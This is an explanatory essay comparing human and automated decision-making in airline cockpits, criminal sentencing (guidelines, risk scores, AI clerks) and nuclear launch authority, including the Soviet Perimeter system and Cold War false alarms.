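In 1981, regulators had a record of more than 19 million departures by two-person jets. No comparable record exists for airliners with one pilot, because the rules require two. McLucas and colleagues also noticed that pilots used to three-person cockpits doubted that two-person crews were as safe, while pilots used to two-person cockpits saw no problem. Pilots today may doubt single-pilot airliners for the same reason, since none of them is used to flying a large jet alone.

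The flight engineer's work was also easier to automate than the second pilot's. It consisted largely of watching and adjusting equipment, and designers could build equipment that needed less of both. The second pilot watches the other pilot, so a machine that took over that job would have to recognise poor decisions as well as equipment faults.

The second pilot is also the backup. Rutten and colleagues put the probability of a sudden and complete incapacitation at about one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65, presumably per hour of flying. Suppose, for illustration, that airlines fly 80 million hours a year and every pilot runs that risk:

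one pilot: 80 million × 1/1,000,000 = 80 flights a year with nobody fit to fly

two pilots: 160 collapses a year × 1/1,000,000 = 0.00016 flights a year on which the other pilot also collapses within the hour

The second figure is equivalent to one such flight about every 6,000 years. It assumes that the two collapses are unrelated, which airlines try to ensure by, for example, giving the pilots different meals. An autopilot can keep an aircraft flying for hours, so the 80 flights would not all crash, but something would have to land them. After airlines removed the engineer, each aircraft still had two people who could land it. The task force's records showed no fatal accident on a scheduled US airline that resulted from a crew member's incapacitation.

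The workforce could also adapt more easily in 1981. The task force's verdict covered new types of aircraft, so older ones designed for three could keep their engineers, and airlines could phase out the job gradually as they retired those aircraft. At Delta and some other airlines, the third seat was the first step towards becoming a captain, so the people in it could move up. Engineers who had trained only as mechanics had worse prospects. It is hard to see what airlines could offer copilots if they removed the second seat, because that is where future captains learn the job.

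### Manufacturers, unions and regulators in 2026

The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of the cruise, provided that new systems and procedures support that pilot. They can point out that airlines already let one pilot fly alone while the other uses the toilet or takes a permitted rest of up to 45 minutes.

Their motive is largely cost, as it was when cockpits last lost a crew member. Boeing's *767-300 Flight Deck* says the company wanted a two-person cockpit for the 757 and 767 to save airlines weight and operating costs. Long flights now often carry relief crew, and letting one pilot sleep while the other flies could reduce the number of pilots needed. But Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' duty hours, and they saw no sign of that. This proposal therefore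 makes most commercial sense as a step towards having one pilot for the whole flight.

The pilots' unions now defend the second pilot with much the same arguments that ALPA once used for the third: workload, incapacitation and another pair of eyes. ALPA now accepts that two-person crews are safe, and its *Aviation's Safeguard* attributes the change of mind to rigorous testing. ALPA's mistake about the third pilot is a reason to be sceptical of its case for the second, but this time independent researchers share its main worries.

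IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, goes further than the researchers and has told the UN's aviation agency that it doubts the risks of single-pilot flying could ever be reduced to a tolerable level. The transport workers' federation ITF is more open about the fact that jobs are also at stake. Its campaign page, *Safety Starts With 2*, calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and warns that cabin crew, ground staff and air traffic controllers would be next.

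The unions have won for now. In *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025), the trade publication AFM linked EASA's pause to union opposition, although the unresolved hazards are reason enough for it. Airbus was expected to continue its research. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 EASA was preparing specific requirements for AI in aviation, including in cockpits. Such systems could help two pilots without replacing either. European rules still require two pilots on every commercial jet, and US rules require at least two on every airline flight.

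Small jets could supply some of the missing experience, but American regulators have become stricter about letting one pilot fly them. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew exemptions that had allowed this on certain Cessna Citation business jets, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the old rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). A month later the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, supported looking for another way to allow single-pilot flights (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

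### When the pilot is the danger

The risk that a pilot will become incapacitated is a good reason to carry two pilots instead of one, but automation could remove that reason. Some small private aircraft already have a system that can choose an airport and land if the pilot collapses. An airliner that could do this reliably in any weather and with damaged equipment would not need a second pilot as a backup, and in most situations it would not need the first pilot either.

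Pilot suicide is also an argument both for and against a second pilot. In March 2015 the copilot of a Germanwings A320 waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked him out and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The second pilot was the danger, but he succeeded because he was alone. Letting one pilot sleep during the cruise would create the same opportunity on every long flight. Rutten and colleagues discuss mental health only briefly, but they note that a security threat might keep the resting pilot from re-entering the cockpit.

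A second pilot can sometimes help when a colleague endangers the flight. In 1982 the captain of a Japan Air Lines DC-8 put engines into reverse just before landing in Tokyo. The copilot and flight engineer struggled to restrain him, and 150 of the 174 people on board survived. On EgyptAir Flight 990 in 1999, the captain returned to the cockpit during a dive but could not save the aircraft. American investigators attributed the dive to the relief copilot's actions, a finding Egypt disputed. Adding a second pilot raises the chance that someone dangerous is in the cockpit, but it also means someone is there who can resist.

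Software could also block dangerous commands, for example by preventing an aircraft from flying into a mountain or by locking out a pilot whose commands made no sense. The software would then hold final authority, and it might overrule a healthy pilot. Something like this happened in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In each, software acting on data from a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

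## Why does a judge, and not a formula, still pass sentence?

When judges pass sentence, they predict whether the offender will reoffend, but they also weigh how serious the crime was, how much the offender is to blame and what the punishment might achieve. Researchers have had formulas for the prediction since the 1920s, and from 1987 to 2005 federal judges in the United States had to follow a formula for the whole sentence. A computer could have applied either kind of formula decades ago. Yet judges still pass sentence, and American federal judges have more freedom in sentencing today than in 1990.

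### Parole scores and the sentencing grid

In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men whom Illinois had paroled, or released early under supervision. He compared them on 21 facts from their prison files, such as the offence, the man's work record and his "social type", which could be "hobo" or "ne'er-do-well". A man scored one point for each fact that placed him in a group that broke parole less often than average. Burgess reported that 1.5% of the men with 16 points or more broke parole, compared with 76% of those with four or fewer. He tested the score on the same men he had used to build it, which makes any formula look more accurate than it is. Illinois began using such scores in the 1930s, but its parole board treated them as advice.

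The push for a sentencing formula came from complaints that judges were inconsistent. In a 1974 experiment, fifty federal judges in and around New York read identical case files and chose a sentence for each. Their sentences for one extortionist ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge who campaigned for reform, had already proposed a commission to write sentencing rules and suggested that computers might help judges apply them.

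In the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, Congress abolished federal parole and set up a commission, whose guidelines took effect in 1987. They centre on a grid with 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence and six columns for the offender's criminal history. Each cell contains a range of months in prison.

Suppose a man with a knife robs a bank of $5,000 and soon pleads guilty. The judge works out the row like this:

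- Robbery starts at level 20.
- Taking a bank's money adds 2, making 22.
- Brandishing the knife adds 3, making 25.
- Pleading guilty early takes off 3, which brings him back to 22.

He has also served two recent prison sentences of more than 13 months. Each is worth three points, and six points put him in category III. His range is 51 to 63 months, as this small part of the grid shows:

| Offence level | Category I (little or no record) | Category III | Category VI (longest record) |
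|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 30–37 months | 37–46 | 63–78 |
| 22 | 41–51 months | 51–63 | 84–105 |
| 25 | 57–71 months | 70–87 | 110–137 |

If he had gone to trial and lost, he would have stayed at level 25 and faced 70 to 87 months.

Until 2005 the judge had to choose a sentence within the range unless the case had some feature that the commission had not adequately considered. Judges still passed sentence, but they had lost much of their control over its length. A human still found the facts, including whether the robber had brandished the knife, but the commission had already decided how many months that would add. Prosecutors gained influence too, because their choice of charge largely determined the starting row.

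Many judges strongly opposed the federal sentencing guidelines. More than 200 ruled them unconstitutional before the Supreme Court upheld them by eight votes to one in *Mistretta v. United States* in 1989. A judge in San Diego resigned over them, and in 1993 two senior judges in New York announced that they would take no more drug cases. But the Court said in *Mistretta* that Congress may control how much discretion judges have over sentences. The main exception is the death penalty. In 1976 the Court struck down a North Carolina law that made a death sentence automatic for first-degree murder, partly because the law left no room to consider the individual defendant.

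### What Booker decided

The guidelines stopped being binding in January 2005, when the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Booker*. A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine with intent to sell it. Based on the jury's findings and his criminal record, the guidelines allowed at most 21 years and 10 months. At the sentencing hearing, the judge decided that Booker had probably dealt in another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings moved him to a higher row of the sentencing table, where the minimum was 30 years, and the judge imposed that minimum.

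Five justices held that this violated the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees a jury trial. If a fact (other than a previous conviction) raises the maximum sentence the law allows, a jury must find it beyond reasonable doubt or the defendant must admit it. As a remedy, a different group of five struck out the provision that made the guidelines binding, so judges must consult them but need not follow them. Only Ruth Bader Ginsburg was in both majorities.

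The ruling gave judges more power, but it rested on the right to a jury. No justice held that a defendant has a right to have a human judge choose the number of months. The justices who dissented on the remedy would have kept the guidelines binding in most cases and had juries find the extra facts. Under their approach, a jury could have decided the weight of the drugs, and the grid would still have largely determined the sentence. Congress can still set mandatory minimum sentences, which a judge has to impose however unjust they seem.

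Judges only gradually used their new freedom to sentence outside the guidelines. Shortly before *Booker*, about 70% of federal sentences fell within the guideline range. In recent years fewer than half have, though prosecutors requested many of the sentences below the range. Every federal sentencing still starts with calculating that range.

### A secret score in Wisconsin

Risk assessments returned to sentencing in the states. In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge a formula that its owner kept secret and that the scores described people like him rather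 than him as an individual.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score as one factor among others, for instance when deciding whether an offender could safely stay in the community under supervision. The court also set limits:

- A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how long the sentence should be.
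- The score may not be the deciding factor on whether the offender can live safely in the community.
- The judge has to give other reasons that support the sentence independently.
- Any report containing the score must warn the judge about its weaknesses, including the secret weighting, the lack of a validation study on Wisconsin's own population, and research suggesting that such tools rate minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often.

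The limits are hard to enforce, since a judge who refuses probation because of a high score will usually send the offender to prison, and can give independent reasons for almost any sentence. But the court indicated that letting the score determine the sentence would raise a constitutional problem, because defendants are entitled to individualised sentences. That reasoning is much closer than *Booker* to an objection in principle to sentencing by formula, although it binds only one state.

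In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Doleac report that other courts have done little to restrict these tools. They counted 28 states where courts used risk assessments at sentencing, and at least seven more where some counties did.

### What judges in Virginia did with the score

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the state aimed to keep a quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, choosing those least likely to reoffend. Its sentencing commission studied 1,500 past offenders and built a checklist to predict whether a person would be convicted of another felony within three years. The checklist included age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record.

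From July 2002, the checklist applied statewide to people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom the guidelines would otherwise have recommended jail or prison. If someone scored below a cutoff, the judge received a worksheet with a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". For an offender facing prison, the alternative was probation or a shorter term in jail. Judges could ignore the recommendation.

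Stevenson and Doleac made four comparisons to find out what difference the score made:

| Comparison | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders just below the cutoff with those just above it | Did the recommendation affect sentences? | Incarceration 6 percentage points less likely, sentences about 23% shorter |
| Eligible with ineligible offenders, before and after the change | Did the policy reduce incarceration or crime? | No net change in incarceration or sentence length; no robust fall in reoffending |
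| The same, split by age | Did the young do worse? | Incarceration 4 points more likely relative to older offenders, sentences 12% longer |
| Simulation in which judges followed every recommendation | What did the judges' discretion change? | Both gaps would have been much larger, at 15 points and 53% |

The first comparison works because people a point on either side of the cutoff are nearly identical, apart from the worksheet's recommendation. If their sentences differ sharply, the recommendation is the likely cause. It clearly had some influence, but judges gave diversion to fewer than half of the offenders recommended for it.

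For the second comparison, the researchers measured how sentences changed after July 2002 for people the checklist covered, and subtracted the change for people it didn't. This removes the effect of anything that applied to everybody, such as a general shift towards harsher sentences. Judges had become more lenient towards low scorers and harsher towards high scorers, and the two effects cancelled out. There was no robust evidence that crime fell, although it should have, since the people behind bars were now the riskier ones. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

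Incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, so the data did not support one possible explanation, that prison makes high-risk people more dangerous. Another possible explanation is that the score was too weak. Even under ideal conditions, predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Predictions this weak can still have some real ability to sort people. Suppose half of a group has a 9% chance of a new conviction and the other half has a 19% chance. The difference between the halves explains only about 2% of the variation, although people in the second half are about twice as likely to be convicted again.

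Stevenson and Doleac consider age the most important explanation. Young people are among the most likely to reoffend, so the checklist gave them high scores. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime. They kept doing so, which limited the effect of one of the score's best predictors. Prosecutors may also be partly responsible, because most convictions came from guilty pleas and prosecutors often negotiated the sentence.

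The researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened across the state, but gaps did widen in the courts that responded most to the score. This was partly because judges there used their discretion to treat high-scoring white defendants more leniently than black defendants with the same score.

The figures above come from the 2019 working paper. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again found that judges changed their sentencing but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, with no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. They also concluded that if Virginia's judges had always followed the recommendations instead of using their final authority to depart from them, there would have been less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young.

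### Why a simulation favoured the algorithm

Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues made the best-known case for the algorithm in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They studied bail, the decision whether to jail a defendant before trial, using hundreds of thousands of cases from New York City. In their simulation, an algorithm that chose whom to jail could cut crime by about 24% without jailing more people. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court, the only risk New York's judges were supposed to consider.

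Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers used the fact that some judges release many more people than others, although they see similar cases. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour they knew, and had the algorithm pick the riskiest to jail until it was jailing as many people as a stricter judge would. Then they compared how the remaining defendants had behaved with how the people released by the stricter judge had behaved.

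Kleinberg and his colleagues simulated what would happen in New York if the algorithm's choice took effect, while Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia judges, who received a recommendation and could reject it. Their results can therefore differ without contradicting each other. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the New York simulation was at level 7 or above, while Virginia was at level 4.

The two also differ on what counts as a mistake. Suppose a jail has one free bed and a judge must jail either a 19-year-old with a 30% chance of reoffending or a 45-year-old with a 20% chance. The algorithm jails the 19-year-old. If the judge jails the older man instead, the simulation records an expected loss of a tenth of a crime and counts it as a prediction error. But the judge may have predicted both risks accurately and decided that a teenager shouldn't go to jail. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that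 bail judges also make such choices, even though bail has a narrower purpose than punishment, and that earlier research therefore exaggerated how badly judges predict.

The quality of the algorithm is a less convincing explanation. Kleinberg and his colleagues used machine learning, while Virginia used a checklist, but Stevenson and Doleac cite research in which a rule with two inputs (age and missed court dates) did almost as well as a machine-learning model with 64.

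A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consult a risk score when deciding bail. It made release without cash bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, unless the judge gave a reason for departing from it. Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly and that judges drifted back towards their old habits within a few years. In a later study, the economist Albright found that judges varied in how closely they followed such recommendations, so lenient recommendations widened the gap between black and white defendants with identical scores.

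Albright also found that a recommendation can change a judge's incentives as well as the judge's information. Virginia's separate checklist for sex offenders may have had a similar effect. The checklist could only raise the top of the recommended range, yet sentences for rape fell on average after the state introduced it. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends does them more damage than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may have made leniency easier to defend politically.

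### Tentative rulings by AI

The newest tools write about a case instead of scoring a defendant. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing Learned Hand, an AI clerk built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reported that six judges and their research attorneys were using it to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, which the judge can still change. Neighbouring Riverside County was testing it for research memos.

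So far the work is mainly civil. The court's contract, worth about $314,000, also allows tests on criminal motions to exclude evidence from a trial and on requests by convicted people to reopen their cases. It would also permit use on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets prisoners argue that racial bias tainted their conviction or sentence, but the court says it has no plans for that. A spokesperson says the court tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided and is months or years away from using it in earnest, though the contract permits tests on live cases.

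Some of the court's judges objected. One feared that colleagues would take the draft as a reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis", which raises the question of who would really be deciding. The same judge also objected that the process "does not treat people as individuals". Loomis made a similar argument, and better software would not resolve it. Shlomo Klapper, the founder of Learned Hand, argues that people can test his product for bias more easily than they can test a judge, though he does not claim that the product is free of bias.

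Litigants may not know when a judge has used the tool. Both counties require disclosure only if generative AI wrote the entire document, so a judge who changed a few sentences of its draft apparently would not have to disclose its use.

Federal judges have also been experimenting with AI. In *Judging AI* (2025), a judge described trying generative AI on the evidence in a long voting-rights trial. An appeals court later commented on a newspaper interview in which a trial judge discussed using AI in an election case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), the appeals judges quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

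In 2025 two federal judges withdrew opinions after errors from AI-assisted drafting. One said the document was a draft that should never have been filed, the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reported. In interim guidance, the federal courts' administrative office cautions judges against delegating core functions, including the decision itself. This is only guidance, and the office does not systematically track such incidents.

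Proposed Rule 707, the courts' main attempt at a binding rule on AI, would not settle who should pass sentence, because it concerns evidence. It would require anyone who offers an AI's output without an expert witness to prove that the output is reliable. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) quotes a law professor's warning that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying, for example, that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. In May, Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) explained that the committee had redrafted the rule after mixed public comments and would study it further. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that this put the rule more than three years from taking effect. By the autumn, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck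 In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

On 4 December 2026, the law professor Lawrence Lessig discussed the rise of AI-written judicial opinions in *Against AI-Shaming v2*. In a companion piece, which Willison (2026) quotes in *A quote from Lawrence Lessig*, he pointed out that important people have always had staff to write for them, and objected to shaming ordinary people for getting the same help from AI. Judges are one example, since law clerks draft many of their opinions. If a judge may sign a clerk's draft after checking it, the objection to an AI's draft has to be about the quality of the draft or of the checking, or about something a clerk brings to the case that software cannot.

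No country is known to have let an AI make the final decision on criminal sentences. Estonia is the most famous supposed exception. The press reported in 2019 that it planned a "robot judge" to settle small claims, but its justice ministry denied in 2022 that it had any such project. China's courts use AI heavily, but guidance from its Supreme People's Court in December 2022 forbids AI from deciding cases in place of a judge and treats its output as reference material. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act takes the same position. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026), which compares how courts in Brazil, China and the United States use AI, opens with Chief Justice John Roberts's prediction that human judges will be around for a while, although AI will significantly affect their work.

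### Nobody can sue the judge

The argument that somebody has to answer for a bad decision applies poorly to judges, because American law almost completely protects them from lawsuits over their rulings. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an Indiana judge could not be sued for approving, without a hearing, the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl who was told she was having her appendix out.

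In August 2026, in *Phillips v. Parlade*, a federal court in Nevada applied the same protection to a judge accused of handing a decision to AI. The case grew out of a divorce. Judge Mari Parlade had rejected five of T. Matthew Phillips's motions because they lacked a required heading. Phillips said the heading was there but not in capital letters. As Yona explains in *No Can Sue*, he took this as proof that software had read the motions and that the judge had not checked its work. He argued that a judge who delegates the whole decision has not performed a judicial act and so loses her immunity.

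The court disagreed. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* (Berman, 2026) quotes its reasoning. Judges keep their immunity unless they act in the clear absence of all jurisdiction or do something that isn't judicial. To decide whether an act is judicial, a court asks whether it is a normal function of a judge, happened in chambers, concerned a case before that judge, and arose from dealings with the judge in an official capacity. The test doesn't depend on how the judge reached the decision. Issuing a ruling in a pending case "is clearly a normal judicial function", so the suit failed.

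The court assumed the accusation was true without deciding whether Parlade had used AI. Berman saw no facts in the decision to support the claim. Phillips was also a weak opponent. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025) lists at least nine earlier federal suits he brought over state court proceedings, all unsuccessful. A better-argued case might get a fuller answer, but immunity this broad makes a different result unlikely. The ruling doesn't permit judges to delegate their decisions, and a litigant can still appeal.

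Personal liability therefore can't explain why judges have kept the power to sentence. Judges weren't liable for damages before AI arrived, and under the Nevada court's reasoning they wouldn't be liable even if they let AI decide everything.

Judges do answer for their decisions in other ways. Higher courts can reverse them, and many American judges depend on voters or politicians to keep their jobs. In Virginia the legislature votes on each judge's reappointment every eight years, and since 2009 it has formally considered how often the judge follows the sentencing guidelines. A judge who worries about reappointment has a reason to follow the formula, because a lenient sentence is easier to defend if a risk score recommended it.

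## Why does a human still decide on nuclear launch?

Nobody can call back a nuclear missile the way a higher court can reverse a judge's ruling. Since the 1950s, machines have done much of the work that comes before and after a launch. The human's part, deciding whether to launch, is small and comes between the two.

### What machines already do

| Stage | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
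| Detecting an attack | Satellites pick up the heat of rocket exhaust, and radars track the missiles | Watch the displays |
| Assessing it | Computers estimate how many missiles are coming and where they will land | Judge whether the warning is real |
| Deciding | Very little | A national leader chooses whether and how to respond |
| Transmitting the order | Networks carry the coded message | Write, authenticate and send it |
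| Firing | The missile steers itself to a stored target | Check the order and turn the keys |

Detection was automated first. In 1958 the US Air Force began running SAGE, a network of computers that turned radar reports into tracks of approaching bombers and could steer fighters towards them. In the early 1960s the Air Force added long-range radars whose computers calculated where incoming missiles would land, and satellites have spotted launches since the 1970s. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes existing early-warning technology as semi-automated and expects that AI could improve how it processes, verifies and presents information.

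Machines can also pass on an order. From the 1960s until 1991, the United States kept a few missiles that carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead, so that a launch order could reach the forces even if an attack destroyed communication networks on the ground. People still had to record the order and fire the missile. As far as anyone knows, no country has automated the decision to launch, although the Soviet Union came close.

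### Ten minutes to decide

A missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and most of that time is gone before a president can use it. Here is a rough budget, with round figures for illustration:

30 minutes of flight − 2 to detect the launch − 3 to assess it − 5 to reach and brief the president − 5 to send the order and fire − 5 for the missiles to get clear = 10 minutes to decide

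Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have only six minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of nuclear attack. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under 15 minutes, which could leave a president no time to decide.

The deadline matters only if the president wants to fire the country's land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. About half of the deployed American warheads are on submarines, which are very hard to find at sea, so the president can instead wait to see whether any warheads explode.

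The US president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, and Congress, the defence secretary and the generals cannot veto the decision. A military aide stays nearby with a briefcase of attack options. To order a launch, the president confirms his identity to the Pentagon with a code from a card.

Everyone further down the chain of command works under the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to handle or fire a nuclear weapon alone. In an underground launch centre, two officers compare the order with codes from a safe, then turn their keys at the same time in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another centre normally has to do the same before any missile launches.

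The rule protects against a rogue officer or a forged order. It does not protect against a bad order from the president, because the crews who fire the missiles check only whether an order is authentic. In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training for a missile crew, asked how he could know that an order had come from a sane president. The air force took him off missile duty and later discharged him. Senior commanders have more room to object than the crews, who have almost no formal authority over whether to fire. General John Hyten, then head of US nuclear forces, said in 2017 that he would tell the president if an order was illegal.

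### The case for letting a machine retaliate

Herman Kahn, a strategist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, imagined an extreme form of automated retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). A computer connected to sensors would watch for, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States and then set off devices that destroyed all human life. Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident, and controllable. His "doomsday machine" does well on most of these criteria, but he rejected it because a failure would kill too many people, and too automatically.

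Two American deterrence experts revived a milder version. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, proposed a system that would direct nuclear forces according to decisions made in advance. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. An enemy holds back only if it expects retaliation.
2. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI are shrinking the time in which American leaders could detect an attack, choose a response and order it.
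3. An enemy might therefore hope to strike before the president could respond.
4. A machine that detected the attack and ordered a response chosen beforehand would be fast enough.
5. The United States should therefore consider building one.

The claim that decision time is shrinking is partly right. Ballistic missiles already travel at hypersonic speed, and submarines have been able to threaten Washington at short notice since the 1960s. The newer weapons are a problem mainly because radar detects them later and their targets are harder to predict.

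A country can leave the launch decision to humans and still be able to retaliate after a surprise attack. Its submarines would survive, and somebody could order them to fire hours later. Governments have also planned, without relying on a computer, for the possibility that everyone with the right to give that order would be dead. President Eisenhower authorised certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. Each new British prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, to be opened if an attack destroys the government.

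The other major objection is that a machine would respond to a false warning as quickly as to a real one. O'Brien (2019) replied to Lowther and McGiffin within a month, arguing in *Whither Skynet?* that an American dead hand should stay "a dead issue".

A nuclear-armed country may not believe a leader who threatens it, because carrying out the threat would start a war that would destroy his own country. Automating the launch could make the threat more believable by removing his chance to reconsider. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), who find the prospect alarming. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* describes their experiment with British members of parliament and the general public. In the scenario, Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on any NATO country that helped. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing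 to back down when Russia had automated it.

These were survey answers, and a real cabinet might behave differently. The experiment does support the idea that automation adds credibility. But Russia was the aggressor in the scenario, so the experiment also suggests that countries could use automatic launch to get away with an invasion, whereas Lowther and McGiffin had a defensive purpose in mind.

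### What the Soviet Union built

Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, noticed that the American proposal resembled Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, brought Perimeter to wide public attention in 1993. The most detailed accounts come from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on it, and from the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed him for *The Dead Hand* (2009).

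By their account, Perimeter went on duty in 1985 and worked in these steps:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for the light, shaking, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. The system checked whether its links to the military leadership still worked.
4. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
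5. If the officers decided to go ahead, they launched command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting orders that fired the surviving missiles.

The transfer of authority was automatic, and so was much of what followed the officers' decision, but people still had to switch the system on and launch the rockets. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise describe a system that delegated launch authority to a lower-level official when it could not reach the leadership. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the launch was at level 5 because it required the officers' approval.

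It is unclear how much of the decision would really have been theirs. They would have been underground and cut off, with instructions for exactly this situation and little information beyond what came from the same sensors. Nobody knows whether they would have obeyed those instructions.

Historians also disagree about whether a version without the officers existed. Hoffman and Yarynich say that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system but the leadership rejected it. Former Soviet officials, however, gave an American defence contractor conflicting accounts in interviews around the end of the Cold War. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in operation, but Russia has not explained how it works today.

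Yarynich thought that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. A Soviet leader who had an uncertain warning and might be dead in ten minutes could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. This argument works for a backup that can act only after it detects explosions, but it is weak support for a machine that fires on warning alone. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it could have done little to deter the United States.

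### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American air defence headquarters in Colorado, showed a massive Soviet attack. Missile crews went on alert. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and established after about six minutes that the alarm was false. A test scenario had got into the live warning system.

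The following June, displays at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the bomber force showed 2 incoming missiles, then 220, then other numbers that made little sense. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's screens showed no missiles, and the officers in charge concluded there was no attack. The same thing happened three days later. Engineers traced the fault to a computer chip, reportedly worth 46 cents, which had been putting 2s into messages that should have contained only zeros.

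On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, could not check the report independently, because Soviet radars would not have seen real missiles until several minutes later. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket exhaust.

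Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, although he often gets the credit for saving the world. If he had reported an attack, his superiors and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would still have had to decide what to do, and they might have spotted the error too. Petrov later said he had been about fifty-fifty on whether the alarm was real.

In each case, humans caught a failure of technology or procedure, although human carelessness probably helped cause the 1979 alarm. The alarms are good evidence that an automatic response to warnings would have been extremely dangerous at the time, but weaker evidence that humans would catch the next one. If a false alarm had led to nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study the record.

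### How much safety a human check adds

Suppose that a machine which fired on its own warnings had a 1% chance of a false launch each year. The chance of at least one over 40 years would be

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33%

If a human stops nine false launches in ten, the yearly chance falls to 0.1% and the total over 40 years to about 4%. That assumes the human does equally well whatever causes the alarm. In 1979 and 1980 the officers could compare one source with another, but Petrov had only the faulty data and his own common sense. Suppose half of the false alarms are like his, and a human stops only one in five of those. The yearly chance is then

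1% × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45%

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of a false launch | Chance over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 1% | 33% |
| Human check that stops nine in ten | 0.1% | 4% |
| Human check, with half the alarms based on data the human cannot test | 0.45% | 17% |

A second source of information may therefore be worth more than a second person looking at the same screen.

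The same figures can test the argument for automatic retaliation. Replacing the better human check with a machine adds 0.9 percentage points a year to the risk of a false launch. To offset that, the machine would have to lower the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by at least 0.9 percentage points. If that chance is below 0.9% to begin with, the machine makes nuclear war more likely even if it deters every attacker.

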